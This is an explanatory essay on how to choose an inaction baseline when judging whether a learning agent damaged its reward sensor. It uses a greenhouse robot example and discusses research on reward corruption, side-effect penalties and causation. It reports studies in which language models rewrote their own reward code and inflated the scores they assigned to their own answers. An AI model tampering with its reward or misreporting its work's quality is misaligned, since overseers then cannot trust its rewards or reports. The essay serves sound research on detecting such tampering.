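# What counts as doing nothing: inaction baselines for judging whether an agent damaged its reward sensor

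## Why a verdict on reward tampering needs a comparison

An inaction baseline is an account of what would have happened if an agent had done nothing. AI safety researchers use such baselines to separate the changes an agent makes to its surroundings from those that would have happened anyway. This distinction is important when the agent's own source of reward changes. Many artificial agents learn from a numerical score, which usually reaches them through a device or program that can break. If it breaks and the score goes up, the designers will want to know whether the agent broke it.

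To judge whether an agent damaged its reward sensor, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This baseline is hard to choose because such an agent acts at every moment, so "doing nothing" doesn't specify what it would have done instead.

### An agent, its reward and a greenhouse

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents with rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which time runs in steps. At step *t* the world is in a state *s*ₜ and the agent takes an action *a*ₜ. A transition rule, T(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and action. Each state yields a reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called a policy, and training adjusts the policy towards the largest possible total reward.

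Suppose a robot tends twelve trays of seedlings in a greenhouse. A camera hangs low over the last tray, angled to capture the whole row. Wet soil is darker than dry soil, so a program counts the dark trays and gives the robot that number as its reward. At each step the robot can drive one tray left or right, spray the tray in front of it at low or high pressure, or take a *no-op*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the no-op as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. The trays dry out over time whatever the robot does.

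The camera is the robot's *reward sensor*, which supplies the information the program uses to compute the reward. The designers want watered plants, so their *intended reward* is the number of trays that are actually wet. The robot receives the *observed reward*, which is the number of trays that look wet in the picture. The two numbers are equal when the lens is clean.

Now suppose that three trays are wet and the robot stands at the last tray, right under the camera. It sprays at high pressure, which waters the tray but also splashes mud over the lens. From then on, all twelve trays look dark. The intended reward rises from three to four, and the observed reward rises from three to twelve.

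### Corruption and tampering

A gap of this kind need not be the agent's doing. Condensation on a cold night could darken the picture just as well. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They model such faults with a corruption function C, which takes a state and the intended reward in that state (they call it the true reward) and returns the observed reward:

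observed reward in *s* = C(*s*, intended reward in *s*)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. C returns the intended reward unchanged where the sensor works, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the intended reward is.

Notice what goes into this function: a state and a number. How the world came to be in that state makes no difference. A lens that fogged up overnight and a lens that the robot splashed can have exactly the same C. Both are cases of *reward corruption*, a gap between observed and intended reward that comes from a fault in the reward process, whoever caused it. (The 2017 usage is wider still. It takes in an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. Nothing had broken there; the designers had scored the wrong thing.)

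No one can tell from the rewards alone that corruption has occurred, either. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues take any intended reward function and any corruption function C, replace each intended reward *r* with 1 − *r*, and adjust C to undo the swap. The observed rewards are identical in both versions, yet a policy that does well on one does badly on the other. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every policy's worst-case shortfall in intended reward is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have. So whoever judges the greenhouse robot needs information from outside the reward record, for instance by feeling the soil.

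*Reward tampering* is narrower than corruption. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term only for an agent's inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, which excludes both the fogged lens and the boat race. The paper defines tampering separately for the two parts of that process.

One part is the reward function, here the counting program. The designers expect the program to match their intentions so long as certain conditions hold, such as that the agent leaves the code alone. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by causing some of these conditions to fail. The greenhouse robot would be tampering if it had network access and overwrote the program with one that always returns twelve. Language models have done something similar in the laboratory. Denison and colleagues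 (2024) trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, and in under one per cent of held-out trials the models rewrote their own reward code without having been trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates this result as only "weakly plausible" evidence of reward hacking, because the training was artificial and the rates were low.

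The other part is the input to the reward function. Designers assume some relation between the facts they care about and the sensor reading, and they tolerate some variation in it, since a camera may swivel a little. An agent tampers with the input if it changes the relation beyond its intended range. The muddy lens is an example. Before the splash, wet trays looked dark and dry ones pale, but afterwards they all look dark. The relation that matters is between the trays and the picture. The relation between the picture and the *whole* state of the greenhouse has not changed, because a muddy camera still shows whatever is in front of it, including the mud.

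Both definitions depend on a causal verb. The agent *causes* conditions to fail, or it *changes* a relation. Judging either requires a comparison with what would have happened had the agent acted differently, and neither definition specifies that alternative. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues loosely describe how to establish the relation between facts and reading, by intervening on a relevant fact one step earlier and looking for an effect on the reading. In the greenhouse, someone could water a dry tray by hand and check whether the picture changes. If there is mud on the lens, the picture stays the same, so the relation has broken down. But this experiment varies the tray, and learning whether the *robot* broke the relation requires varying what the robot did. The paper does use a fixed comparison policy in one of its remedies, where the agent optimises the reward function that would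 have resulted had it followed a policy chosen for safety. In the paper's gridworld of rocks and diamonds, however, that policy goes to the user and stays there, so it is not a policy of doing nothing.

In the formal model of reward-function tampering, the conditions the designers rely on are a set of state-action pairs. The designers could avoid the causal verb by using the same idea for the camera. They would remove "spray while under the camera" from a list of permitted pairs, and could then find the robot in breach without imagining an alternative course of events. This works for acts they foresaw, but a breach doesn't establish damage, since the lens may have fogged over an hour before the robot arrived. The list also depends on a comparison made earlier, when the designers worked out which actions dirty a lens that would otherwise have stayed clean.

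### The but-for test

Lawyers have long made comparisons of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant explicit standard in Anglo-American tort and criminal law is the *but-for test*. Under this test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The philosopher David Lewis expressed the same idea when he held that a cause makes a difference, and that the difference must be from what would have happened without it.

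When the robot sprayed, mud hit the camera lens. If the robot had taken the no-op instead, the lens would have stayed clean and the program would have correctly counted three dark trays, so by this test the robot is responsible for the damage. On the foggy night, the lens would have fogged over even if the robot had taken the no-op, so the robot is not responsible.

That comparison assumes the no-op without arguing for it. The but-for test removes the spray, so some other action has to take its place. The same problem appears in the legal literature, in the case of a defendant who destroys a life preserver on a tug before a crewman falls overboard and drowns. Part of the difficulty is evidence, since it may be unclear whether anyone would have thrown the preserver in time and far enough. The greenhouse designers could get around that part with a good simulator, by rewinding to the moment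 before the spray and running it again. The other part is what it means to remove the defendant's act. A court must imagine something in its place, which might be a preserver hanging ready on its hook or one that heavy seas had already destroyed. A simulator can't settle this, because someone has to supply the action it runs instead of the spray.

In a Markov decision process, the transition rule T(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) gives no next state without an action, so an agent's action can only be removed by replacing it with another. This rules out what Lewis wanted to imagine, the cause "completely and cleanly excised from history". The but-for test must instead compare two actions, and it is met when the damage follows from *a* and would not have followed from *a′*.

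The choice of *a′* can reverse the verdict even when the physical facts are the same. Suppose that even a low-pressure spray under the camera throws up enough mud to cover the lens, and that the robot normally sprays dry trays at low pressure. If *a′* is what the robot would otherwise have done, it may well be a low-pressure spray. The lens then gets muddy either way, and the robot is cleared. With the no-op as *a′*, the robot is held responsible for the muddy lens.

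The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it, and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if the alternative was to leave the shop without the cake, but not if the alternative was to pay for it. Jonathan Schaffer and other "contrastivists" conclude that causal claims leave these alternatives unstated, and that their full form is "*c* rather than *c\** caused *e* rather than *e\**." Lewis thought that an event's causes don't depend on context, which only affects which of them are worth mentioning. A program that computes the verdict needs some alternative *a′* as input on either view, so its designer doesn't have to settle the dispute.

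Choosing what counts as doing nothing seems much easier in other settings, such as chess. The rules forbid passing, but if a player did pass, the pieces would stay where they were and the opponent would move. A chessboard does not change between turns, so leaving the board alone is the same as making no move. In the greenhouse, the two are different because the soil dries while the robot waits, and the robot's controller must send its motors and valves *some* signal at every step. If the power fails while the valve is open, one kind of valve shuts and another stays open and floods the tray, and it is unclear which of these counts as the robot doing nothing. The starting-state, inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines described by Krakovna and colleagues also differ on when doing nothing begins.

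### Cause, incentive and intention

Someone who asks whether the robot tampered with its camera may want to know whether it caused the damage, had an incentive to cause it, or intended to cause it. People confuse these questions, but only the first needs a baseline of doing nothing.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses incentives with causal influence diagrams, which represent an agent's decisions, its utility and everything else as nodes joined by causal arrows. The robot can have an incentive to control the lens only if a directed path runs from its action through the lens to its reward. As a first approximation, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) defines this incentive by comparing the robot's utility with what it would be if the lens were in the state that some other decision would have left it in. Any other decision will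 do, so the definition doesn't require specifying which one counts as inaction.

In the greenhouse, the diagram has a path from the spray through the lens and the picture to the reward. This path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the quantities along it may not depend on one another. A diagram can establish for certain only that an incentive is absent. Even if the incentive is real, it does not show that the robot caused the dark picture. The robot gains just as much from a dark picture on the night when condensation fogs the lens while the robot stands idle at the far end of the row.

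Judging whether an agent intended an outcome does require a comparison, but the alternative can be any action the agent might have taken, including doing nothing. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose, as a first version of their definition, that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

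Two greenhouse robots could spray the last tray and muddy the lens in exactly the same way, but differ in whether they intended the damage. Ward and colleagues judge intention by the agent's own model of the world, in which the action must be a cause of the outcome. The first robot's planning model includes the splash and the reading of twelve that follows. If driving away were guaranteed to muddy the lens too, it would be just as good as spraying for this robot, so the robot intended the damage. The second robot's model contains no link between spraying and the lens. It sprayed to raise the count from three to four, so it did not intend the damage. Under the but-for test, with the no-op as the alternative to spraying, both robots caused the damage.

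## Deciding which action counts as doing nothing

The but-for test needs an alternative action *a′*, and the designers have several options. They could use a step with the robot switched off, or a history in which nobody ever switched it on. They could write a standing policy for the robot to follow in the comparison. Or they could consider everything the robot might have done, instead of singling out one action. Each option can give the right answer for the splashed lens, but each gives a wrong answer in some other case. Below, a test *charges* the robot if it attributes the damage to the robot, and *clears* the robot otherwise.

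### Switching the agent off for one step

The no-op switches the agent off for a single step. An *inaction policy* is a rule for what the agent does at each step when it "does nothing". Krakovna and colleagues use the policy that always takes the no-op, though they note that other rules are possible. They write I(*s*) for the state the inaction policy leads to from state *s*. In a world where nothing changes by itself, I(*s*) = *s*. In the greenhouse the soil dries, so the soil in the trays is slightly drier and paler in I(*s*) than in *s*.

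The no-op is convenient because it is already in the agent's action set and nobody has to decide what the agent ought to have been doing. Anyone with a good simulator can run it from any state, alongside the action the robot actually took. Krakovna and colleagues did this in their gridworlds (toy environments made of square cells), using a perfect model of the environment to get the outcome of every no-op. For many machines the no-op is also harmless. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a cleaning robot as an example.

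An agent that is switched off may still move, however. Philosophers met this problem when they tried to separate what people do from what they merely allow. Alan Donagan proposed asking what would have happened if the person had abstained from intervening in the course of nature, much as if they had been asleep. Jonathan Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention*, points out that a body left to the course of nature may well move. In one of his cases, a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff, and a man feels a spasm that would make his leg kick a rock into its path and stop it. He holds his leg still and the vehicle goes over. By Donagan's test he made that happen, because without his effort his leg would have kicked the rock.

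Machines can also move involuntarily. Suppose the greenhouse robot carries a brush on a spring-loaded arm that a motor holds back. Without power, the arm swings out and scratches the lens. If the robot swings the arm out under its own power, the no-op comparison doesn't count the scratch as damage by the robot, because switching the robot off would have caused the same scratch.

### Never having switched it on

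A more drastic comparison removes the agent altogether. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were looking for a way to let a powerful AI do its task without changing much else. As their baseline they chose the world in which nobody had successfully turned it on. For that world to have a definite probability, there must be some chance that the AI stays off. They therefore imagine that the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Write X for the signal getting through and ¬X for its failure. For any feature A of the world, such as a clean lens, one then compares

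P(A | X) with P(A | ¬X).

The designers can make ¬X as unlikely as they please, because a conditional probability does not depend on how probable its condition is.

This baseline needs no null action, and it detects any change the agent causes just by being present. Lindner and colleagues say this is how it differs from the no-op baseline used in later work.

The no-op and never-deployed comparisons give different results for a parked robot. The designers set the robot down at the last tray, where its mast happens to block the camera. The picture goes black, so the program counts twelve dark trays when only three are wet. The robot takes the no-op at every step. The mast would stand in the same place under the no-op policy, so the robot does not count as having damaged the sensor under the no-op comparison. If nobody had deployed the robot, the camera would have had a clear view, so the robot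 does count as having damaged it under the never-deployed comparison.

The never-deployed comparison has found something real, since putting the robot there did black out the picture. But putting it there was the designers' act. Reward tampering requires something the agent itself brought about, and never having existed was not among the robot's options. For a verdict on tampering, then, the no-op gives the better answer. The never-deployed baseline is more useful to designers who want to know whether their installation works. (If the robot had driven to the camera itself and then idled there, the no-op verdict would depend on the moment at which the comparison begins.)

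Removing an agent can also let someone else take its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan in which a king refuses to feed his younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, yet the king let him die rather than killing him. Similarly, if the greenhouse owners had never bought a robot, they might have hired a gardener who wiped the lens every evening. Under the never-deployed comparison, condensation on the lens would then count as damage by the robot, even though the robot had no part in it.

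People would also react to the failed start. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that humans would probably just try turning the AI on again. The comparison world would then contain the robot too, only an hour late. If it went on to splash the lens in the same way, the lens would end up muddy in both histories, and the robot would be judged not to have damaged it. They point to possible remedies without working them out. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is active. Then only its decisions, not its mere existence, would make a visible difference. That might work for a program on a server, but a robot that drives up and down a greenhouse is hard to hide.

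Conditioning on ¬X introduces another error, because a failed signal is evidence about other things. If the robot and the camera share a power line, a failed start suggests a power cut, which would also have blacked out the picture. Random noise in a gas is a sensible choice because it gives little information about the rest of the greenhouse. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a counterfactual supposition may suit someone interested in the causal consequences of X, but they use conditional probability for simplicity. That simplification matters here because a verdict on sensor damage is about causal consequences.

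### When the no-op breaks or repairs the sensor

Krakovna and colleagues describe a weakness in their own choice of no-op. A car on a winding road needs constant steering, so doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. In their example, an agent that spills coffee in the car gets no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too.

The same reasoning excuses far more than coffee. Write D(*a*) for the set of things that end up damaged after action *a*. The no-op comparison charges the agent only with

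D(*a*) minus D(no-op),

that is, with whatever the action damages and the no-op would have spared. A crash puts the whole car into D(no-op). Say the car earns its reward through a camera behind the windscreen, which measures how well it keeps to its lane. The car jolts over a kerb and knocks the camera askew, and from then on the program reads every position as perfect. The crash would have wrecked the camera anyway, so the comparison clears the car. If the car had instead corrupted a reward server in another city, the comparison would still charge it, because the crash would not have reached the server. The excuse extends exactly as far as the wreckage.

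Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, extend the worry to any task that takes a series of actions and where a sudden interruption does harm. Using a baseline in which the agent never acted at all doesn't always help either. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that takes over driving from a human. The car is already moving when the agent's history starts, so it would have crashed under that baseline too.

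The obvious remedy is a better inaction policy. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road", under which the comparison car keeps its camera intact, so the test counts the damage against the car that jumped the kerb. Lindner and colleagues also want the baseline to represent a safe policy and propose that experts design it, though they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. The gridworld policy of going to the user and staying there, from the work on reward tampering, is another fixed policy of this sort. The drawback is that such policies are less general. A greenhouse robot can't use "follow the road", so someone would have to write a separate rule for it, perhaps "drive up and down the row without spraying".

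A fixed policy can also fail as a baseline if it relies on the sensor that the agent has damaged. Suppose the policy is to follow the road, and the car has knocked its camera askew. If the comparison starts after that, the simulated car has to follow the road with a crooked camera and may steer into a ditch. If it does, the real car can then do as much harm without it counting as damage as it could under the no-op baseline. The designers can avoid this if their simulator gives the policy the true position of the road, but then the policy has information that the real car can no longer get from its camera.

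The but-for test can also blame an agent for damage it didn't cause, if the no-op would have triggered a repair. Engineers often install a monitoring program that restarts equipment when a controller stops sending signals. One in the greenhouse might wipe the lens and recalibrate the camera whenever the robot sends no signal for a step. One cold night, condensation fogs the lens while the robot is watering trays at the far end of the row. If the robot had taken the no-op, the monitor would have cleaned the lens, so the test counts the fog as damage the robot caused. This is the opposite of the error on the winding road, where the no-op destroys the sensor and the test therefore excuses real damage.

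The designers could get a better null action for this purpose by adding an idle command that keeps the signal going while the motors rest. But the null action would no longer have the same effect as switching the robot off, and they would be choosing it because they had already decided that the monitor's response to silence should not count.

### Counting everything the agent could have done

Bennett's own theory avoids these choices because it doesn't single out any action. It can be pictured as a square containing every way a person could move at a given moment, including staying still. A line separates the movements that would lead to some outcome from those that would not. If the outcome follows from only a tiny part of the square, the person's conduct is *positively* relevant to it, which roughly means they made it happen. If it follows from nearly the whole square, their conduct is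 *negatively* relevant, which roughly means they let it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a slug. Few of the things I could do right now would cover it in salt, so if I salt it, I am positively relevant to its death. If it dies because I fail to move it out of the path of a car, I am negatively relevant, because nearly everything else I could have done would also have left it there.

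Donagan's test and Bennett's use the same square, but Donagan asks which side of the line contains the point at which the person abstains, while Bennett asks which side is much larger.

The count applies only where an agent's conduct could have made a difference. In an example from *Positive and Negative Relevance* (Bennett 1983), the Emperor of Japan did not open a certain railway gate and could not have closed it, so his conduct has no relevance to its being open. The conduct of anyone who could have closed the gate and didn't is negatively relevant, even if closing it was never their job. Designers can therefore use the count without first deciding what their agent ought to have done.

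The greenhouse robot has five available actions, including the no-op. In the first case, it stands under the camera, and only the high-pressure spray would throw mud onto the lens. The other four actions would leave the lens clear, so if the robot sprays at high pressure, it is responsible for the damage according to the count. In the second case, a clump of wet moss is sliding down the glass roof towards the lens, and only a high-pressure jet would knock it aside. The robot drives left and the moss covers the lens. Only one of the five actions would have kept the lens clear, so according to the count the robot allowed the damage and is not responsible for it. Comparing the robot's action with the no-op gives the same verdict as the count in each case.

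The tests disagree when the no-op affects the sensor differently from every other action. Suppose the camera hangs from a loose bracket, so that any vibration brings it down, and the robot drives left. The robot is responsible for the fall under the no-op comparison but not under the count, because again only one action in five, the no-op, would have left the sensor sound. Now suppose fine dust settles on the lens unless something stirs the air, as any of the other four actions would. If the robot takes the no-op, it is responsible under the count. It can't be responsible under the no-op comparison, because that test would compare the no-op with itself.

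Warren Quinn used a similar pair of cases against Bennett, with an explosion in place of the camera. Bennett accepts the verdict on stillness and thinks people resist it only because staying still is so rarely the only way to produce an interesting outcome. That is a fair reply about the dust, but it doesn't address the loose bracket, where using the count means excusing an act that plainly did the damage.

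Bennett's count works badly for short lists of actions. He wants an extremely uneven split, and says his question has no answer when neither side is much larger. If both sprays muddied the lens, the split would be two against three, which is too even to give an answer. Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, mentions an almost paralysed man who can leave his finger where it is, press a button, or press it harder. Two of his three options call the nurse, so Bennett's account seems to make calling the nurse an omission. Woollard thinks a more careful account of which movements are "possible" would solve this, but a robot with five commands is in much the same position as the man.

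The robot's designers can even reverse the verdict by rewriting its list of actions. If they replace the single high-pressure spray with ten numbered settings, all of which muddy the lens, the robot has fourteen actions and ten of them do damage. Counting actions previously led to blaming the robot but now favours clearing it, even though the water, the mud and the camera are the same.

Bennett tried to prevent this sort of thing by measuring how specific a description of a movement is, instead of counting movements one by one. Woollard shows that his measure can contradict itself. "He moves his head up" and "he moves his head down" look equally specific, yet there may be many more ways of moving the whole body that lower the head than ways that raise it. She proposes to describe each movement by how far every muscle lengthens or contracts over time, and to define a distance between movements.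 Let M*ᵣ*(S) be the smallest number of balls of radius *r* that will cover a set of movements S. Then

S₁ is larger than S₂ if M*ᵣ*(S₁) > M*ᵣ*(S₂) for every small enough *r*.

This carries over to robots, with motors and valves in place of muscles. On a finite list of commands, the measure is the same as a plain count, because small enough balls contain one command each. It helps only if the designers apply it to the continuous range of motor and valve positions behind the commands. Dividing the high-pressure range into ten settings then does not change its size.

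Bennett eventually concedes part of the argument to Donagan. He thinks people confidently call something "allowing" only when both tests classify it that way. The designers of the greenhouse robot could likewise run both the no-op comparison and the count, and have someone examine the cases where the two disagree, such as the loose bracket and the settling dust.

### An agent that cannot leave its reward alone

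The greenhouse robot can drive to the far end of the row and leave the camera alone. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, study an agent with no such option. In their "Self-Grading" decision process, the agent is a language model and each action is a pair (*y*, *g*), where *y* is a written answer and *g* is a score between 0 and 1 that the model assigns to that answer. The intended reward is the true quality of the answer, but the observed reward is *g*, so every action the model can take sets its own observed reward.

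A model gets more reward by inflating its scores than by scoring itself honestly. Let *r* be the highest score it could honestly expect, which is below 1 because its answers are imperfect, and let γ be the discount factor applied to later rewards. A model that always gives itself full marks collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). A model that scores itself honestly once and gives itself full marks from then on collects at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Scoring itself honestly even once therefore lowers its total reward by at least 1 − *r*.

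Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the *Control* condition, the model only answered, and an external grade was the reward. In the *Honest* condition, the model also scored itself, but this score did not affect the reward. In the *Selfgrade* condition, the model's own score was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same self-assessment prompt, so the extra score inflation under Selfgrade comes from the link between score and reward.

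On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define inflation as the average self-assigned score minus average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and about 0.55 under Honest, where the models gained nothing by inflating their scores. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Inflating scores did not always mean giving up on the task, since Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right.

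Most people would say that a model corrupted its reward if it gave itself 0.95 for a poor summary, but it is hard to reach that verdict from any notion of doing nothing. If nobody had deployed the model, there would be no summary and no reward to compare. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as a "do nothing" output, but an empty string contains no score, so someone would have to decide what reward to assign when the score is missing. If that reward is zero, a model that accurately gives itself 0.20 has raised its reward above the baseline, and the comparison penalizes the model for scoring itself accurately. A score of 0.5 is no more neutral, because it is also a judgment of the summary's quality.

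Bennett's count gives a worse result. If an answer's true quality is 0.20 and any score within 0.05 of that counts as honest, honest scores fill a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. The other nine-tenths misreport the quality, so under Bennett's count misreporting is an omission and the model is cleared.

That leaves a fixed policy, and the natural one is to give the answer the score it deserves. The inflation figures are already based on this policy, since they subtract accuracy from the score. But a model that stopped acting would not produce an honest score, because doing so requires it to assess its answer and report the result. The designers also have to define what the answer deserves. For the summaries, Africa and Ting used ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The honest score is therefore a norm set by the designers, and a verdict based on it means that the model fell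 short of that norm.

Another possible default is the score a model gives when that score doesn't affect its reward, as in the Honest condition. Experimenters can measure this habitual score without deciding how the model ought to behave, and using it as the baseline gives a much smaller figure for the damage. Scores on summaries were inflated by about 0.92 relative to an honest score, which is how wrong the reward was. The habitual score was already 0.55 too high, so inflation relative to it was about 0.37, which is how much the link to reward added.

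### Checking a proposed no-op

If an agent has a candidate null action, its designers can test that action before trusting any judgment based on it.

1. **It exists in every state.** Run it from awkward states as well as convenient ones, such as halfway between two trays with the valve open. The self-grading model has no null action in any state.
2. **The agent can repeat it.** Run it for a hundred steps. A monitoring program may tolerate three silent steps and reset the camera on the fourth.
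3. **The sensor evolves under it as it would with the agent absent.** Lift the robot out of the greenhouse, record the camera's readings for a day, and compare them with a day of no-ops under similar weather. A mast in front of the lens will show up at once.
4. **It is not itself harmful.** Look for damage to the sensor and to everything near it, because the comparison will never charge the agent with breaking something that the no-op would have broken too.

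## Deciding when the comparison begins: starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

Once the greenhouse designers have a no-op they trust, they still have to decide how many of the robot's actions to replace with it. To find out what the robot has changed by noon, they could simulate the morning with the robot idle the whole time or only for the last step. They could also skip the simulation and compare noon with dawn.

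The options are the starting-state, inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines. Researchers developed them to train agents that leave their surroundings alone, and some of the arguments for and against them apply only to training.

### The side-effect penalty

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna defines a side effect as an impact on the environment that an agent doesn't need in order to achieve its objective. Nobody can list every such effect in advance, so Krakovna and colleagues subtract a general penalty from the reward. At each step the agent receives

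r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state the action leads to, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, and d measures the distance between the two. β sets how much the agent is penalized for that distance.

The penalty applies to every change the agent makes, including the ones its task requires. Suppose a vase stands on the shortest path across a room. Walking through it would save the agent only a second or two, which isn't worth the penalty, so the agent goes around. An agent making an omelette is also penalized for breaking the eggs, but the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

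### Where each baseline branches off

Write sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the state at step *t* if the agent takes its first *k* actions as it really did and the no-op from then on. The baselines are then

- starting state: s′ₜ = s₀
- inaction: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾
- stepwise inaction: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

In a world without chance, the inaction baseline is the function I applied *t* times to s₀, and the stepwise-inaction baseline is I(sₜ₋₁). At step 3 the histories look like this:

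```
what happened       s₀ ───a₀───▶ s₁ ───a₁───▶ s₂ ───a₂───▶ s₃
starting state      s₀
inaction            s₀ ──no-op─▶ ·  ──no-op─▶ ·  ──no-op─▶ s₃⁽⁰⁾
stepwise inaction   s₀ ───a₀───▶ s₁ ───a₁───▶ s₂ ──no-op─▶ s₃⁽²⁾
```

Suppose three trays are wet at the start and one wet tray dries at each step. The robot drives, then sprays a dry tray, then drives again. The table shows the number of wet trays in the greenhouse and in each baseline state.

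| After step | Actual | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (drive) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (spray) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (drive) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The robot's only action on the trays was to wet one of them at step 2. The stepwise-inaction baseline differs from the actual count only at that step. The inaction baseline differs at steps 2 and 3, and would keep differing for as long as the extra tray stayed wet. The starting-state baseline differs at every step, mostly because of evaporation.

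A penalty draws the agent towards the baseline state, which only helps if the designers would be happy with that state. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) links each baseline to a different assumption about how the world comes to suit the designers' goals. Using the starting state assumes that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived, as if the greenhouse gardener had set out the trays at dawn and gone home. Using inaction assumes that processes already under way will arrange it, as if the gardener were working through a fixed list of jobs all morning. Using stepwise inaction assumes that those processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does, as if the gardener were watching the robot and adjusting.

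Such assumptions are often reasonable in places where people live and work. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that people may have improved an environment before an agent enters it, and that their continued activity may move it closer to states they want.

### Starting the comparison now

Naiff and Goel describe a *future-inaction* baseline for an agent that is still deciding what to do. At step *t* the agent compares two futures. In one it takes the no-op for the next *h* steps. In the other it takes the action aₜ, which leads to sₜ₊₁, and then the no-op for the remaining *h* − 1 steps. Without chance, the comparison is between

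Iʰ(sₜ) and Iʰ⁻¹(sₜ₊₁),

where Iʰ means I applied *h* times. With *h* = 1 this is the stepwise-inaction baseline. A larger *h* also takes in consequences that need time to appear.

With the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent needs only causal reasoning, because it is predicting the effects of an action it has not yet taken. The inaction baseline requires counterfactual reasoning about a past in which the agent did not act. Stepwise inaction loses this advantage when someone judges damage after the fact, because the action is then in the past whichever baseline they use.

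If the agent weighs a plan of *h* steps instead of a single action, the comparison becomes an inaction baseline that starts at step *t* and lasts *h* steps. In the notation above, the starting point *k* can be any number from 0 to *t* − 1, with inaction at one end and stepwise inaction at the other. Naiff and Goel see some merit in intermediate values. An agent with a very early starting point may try to reverse something it did long ago, and by then people may have made plans that depend on it.

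### The sushi and vase experiments

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines by training agents in gridworlds with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state and corrects them after every step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, acting at random at first, then gradually less often, and not at all in the last 1,000. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best, so a poor result can't simply be blamed on a badly chosen β. They measured performance with a score the agent never saw, scaled so that 1 is the best possible and 0 is the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

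They also varied the distance. *Unreachability* is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), where R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. R is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, R also shrinks by one per cent for each step of the journey. *Relative reachability* considers every state *s* the agent might want to reach and averages what it has lost:

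d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = average over all *s* of max(R(s′ₜ; *s*) − R(sₜ; *s*), 0)

*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of reward functions and compares how much of each reward the agent could collect from sₜ and from s′ₜ. Truncation takes the maximum of the difference and zero, so only losses count. The experimenters also ran versions with absolute differences, which penalise the agent for gaining options as well as losing them.

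The sushi world is a restaurant with a conveyor belt. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. With no penalty, the agent usually left the sushi alone and scored 0.8.

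With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent knocked the sushi off the belt and scored 0. The sushi is intact in the starting state, and once the person has eaten it, the agent can't reach any state that contains it. The agent avoids that loss by keeping the person from eating it. This is *interference*: the agent prevents a change it would not have caused, to avoid being penalized for it. Interfering doesn't reduce the agent's reward in this environment, so even a weak penalty can make it interfere. Under the inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines, the person eats the sushi in the comparison world too, and agents with these baselines performed almost perfectly.

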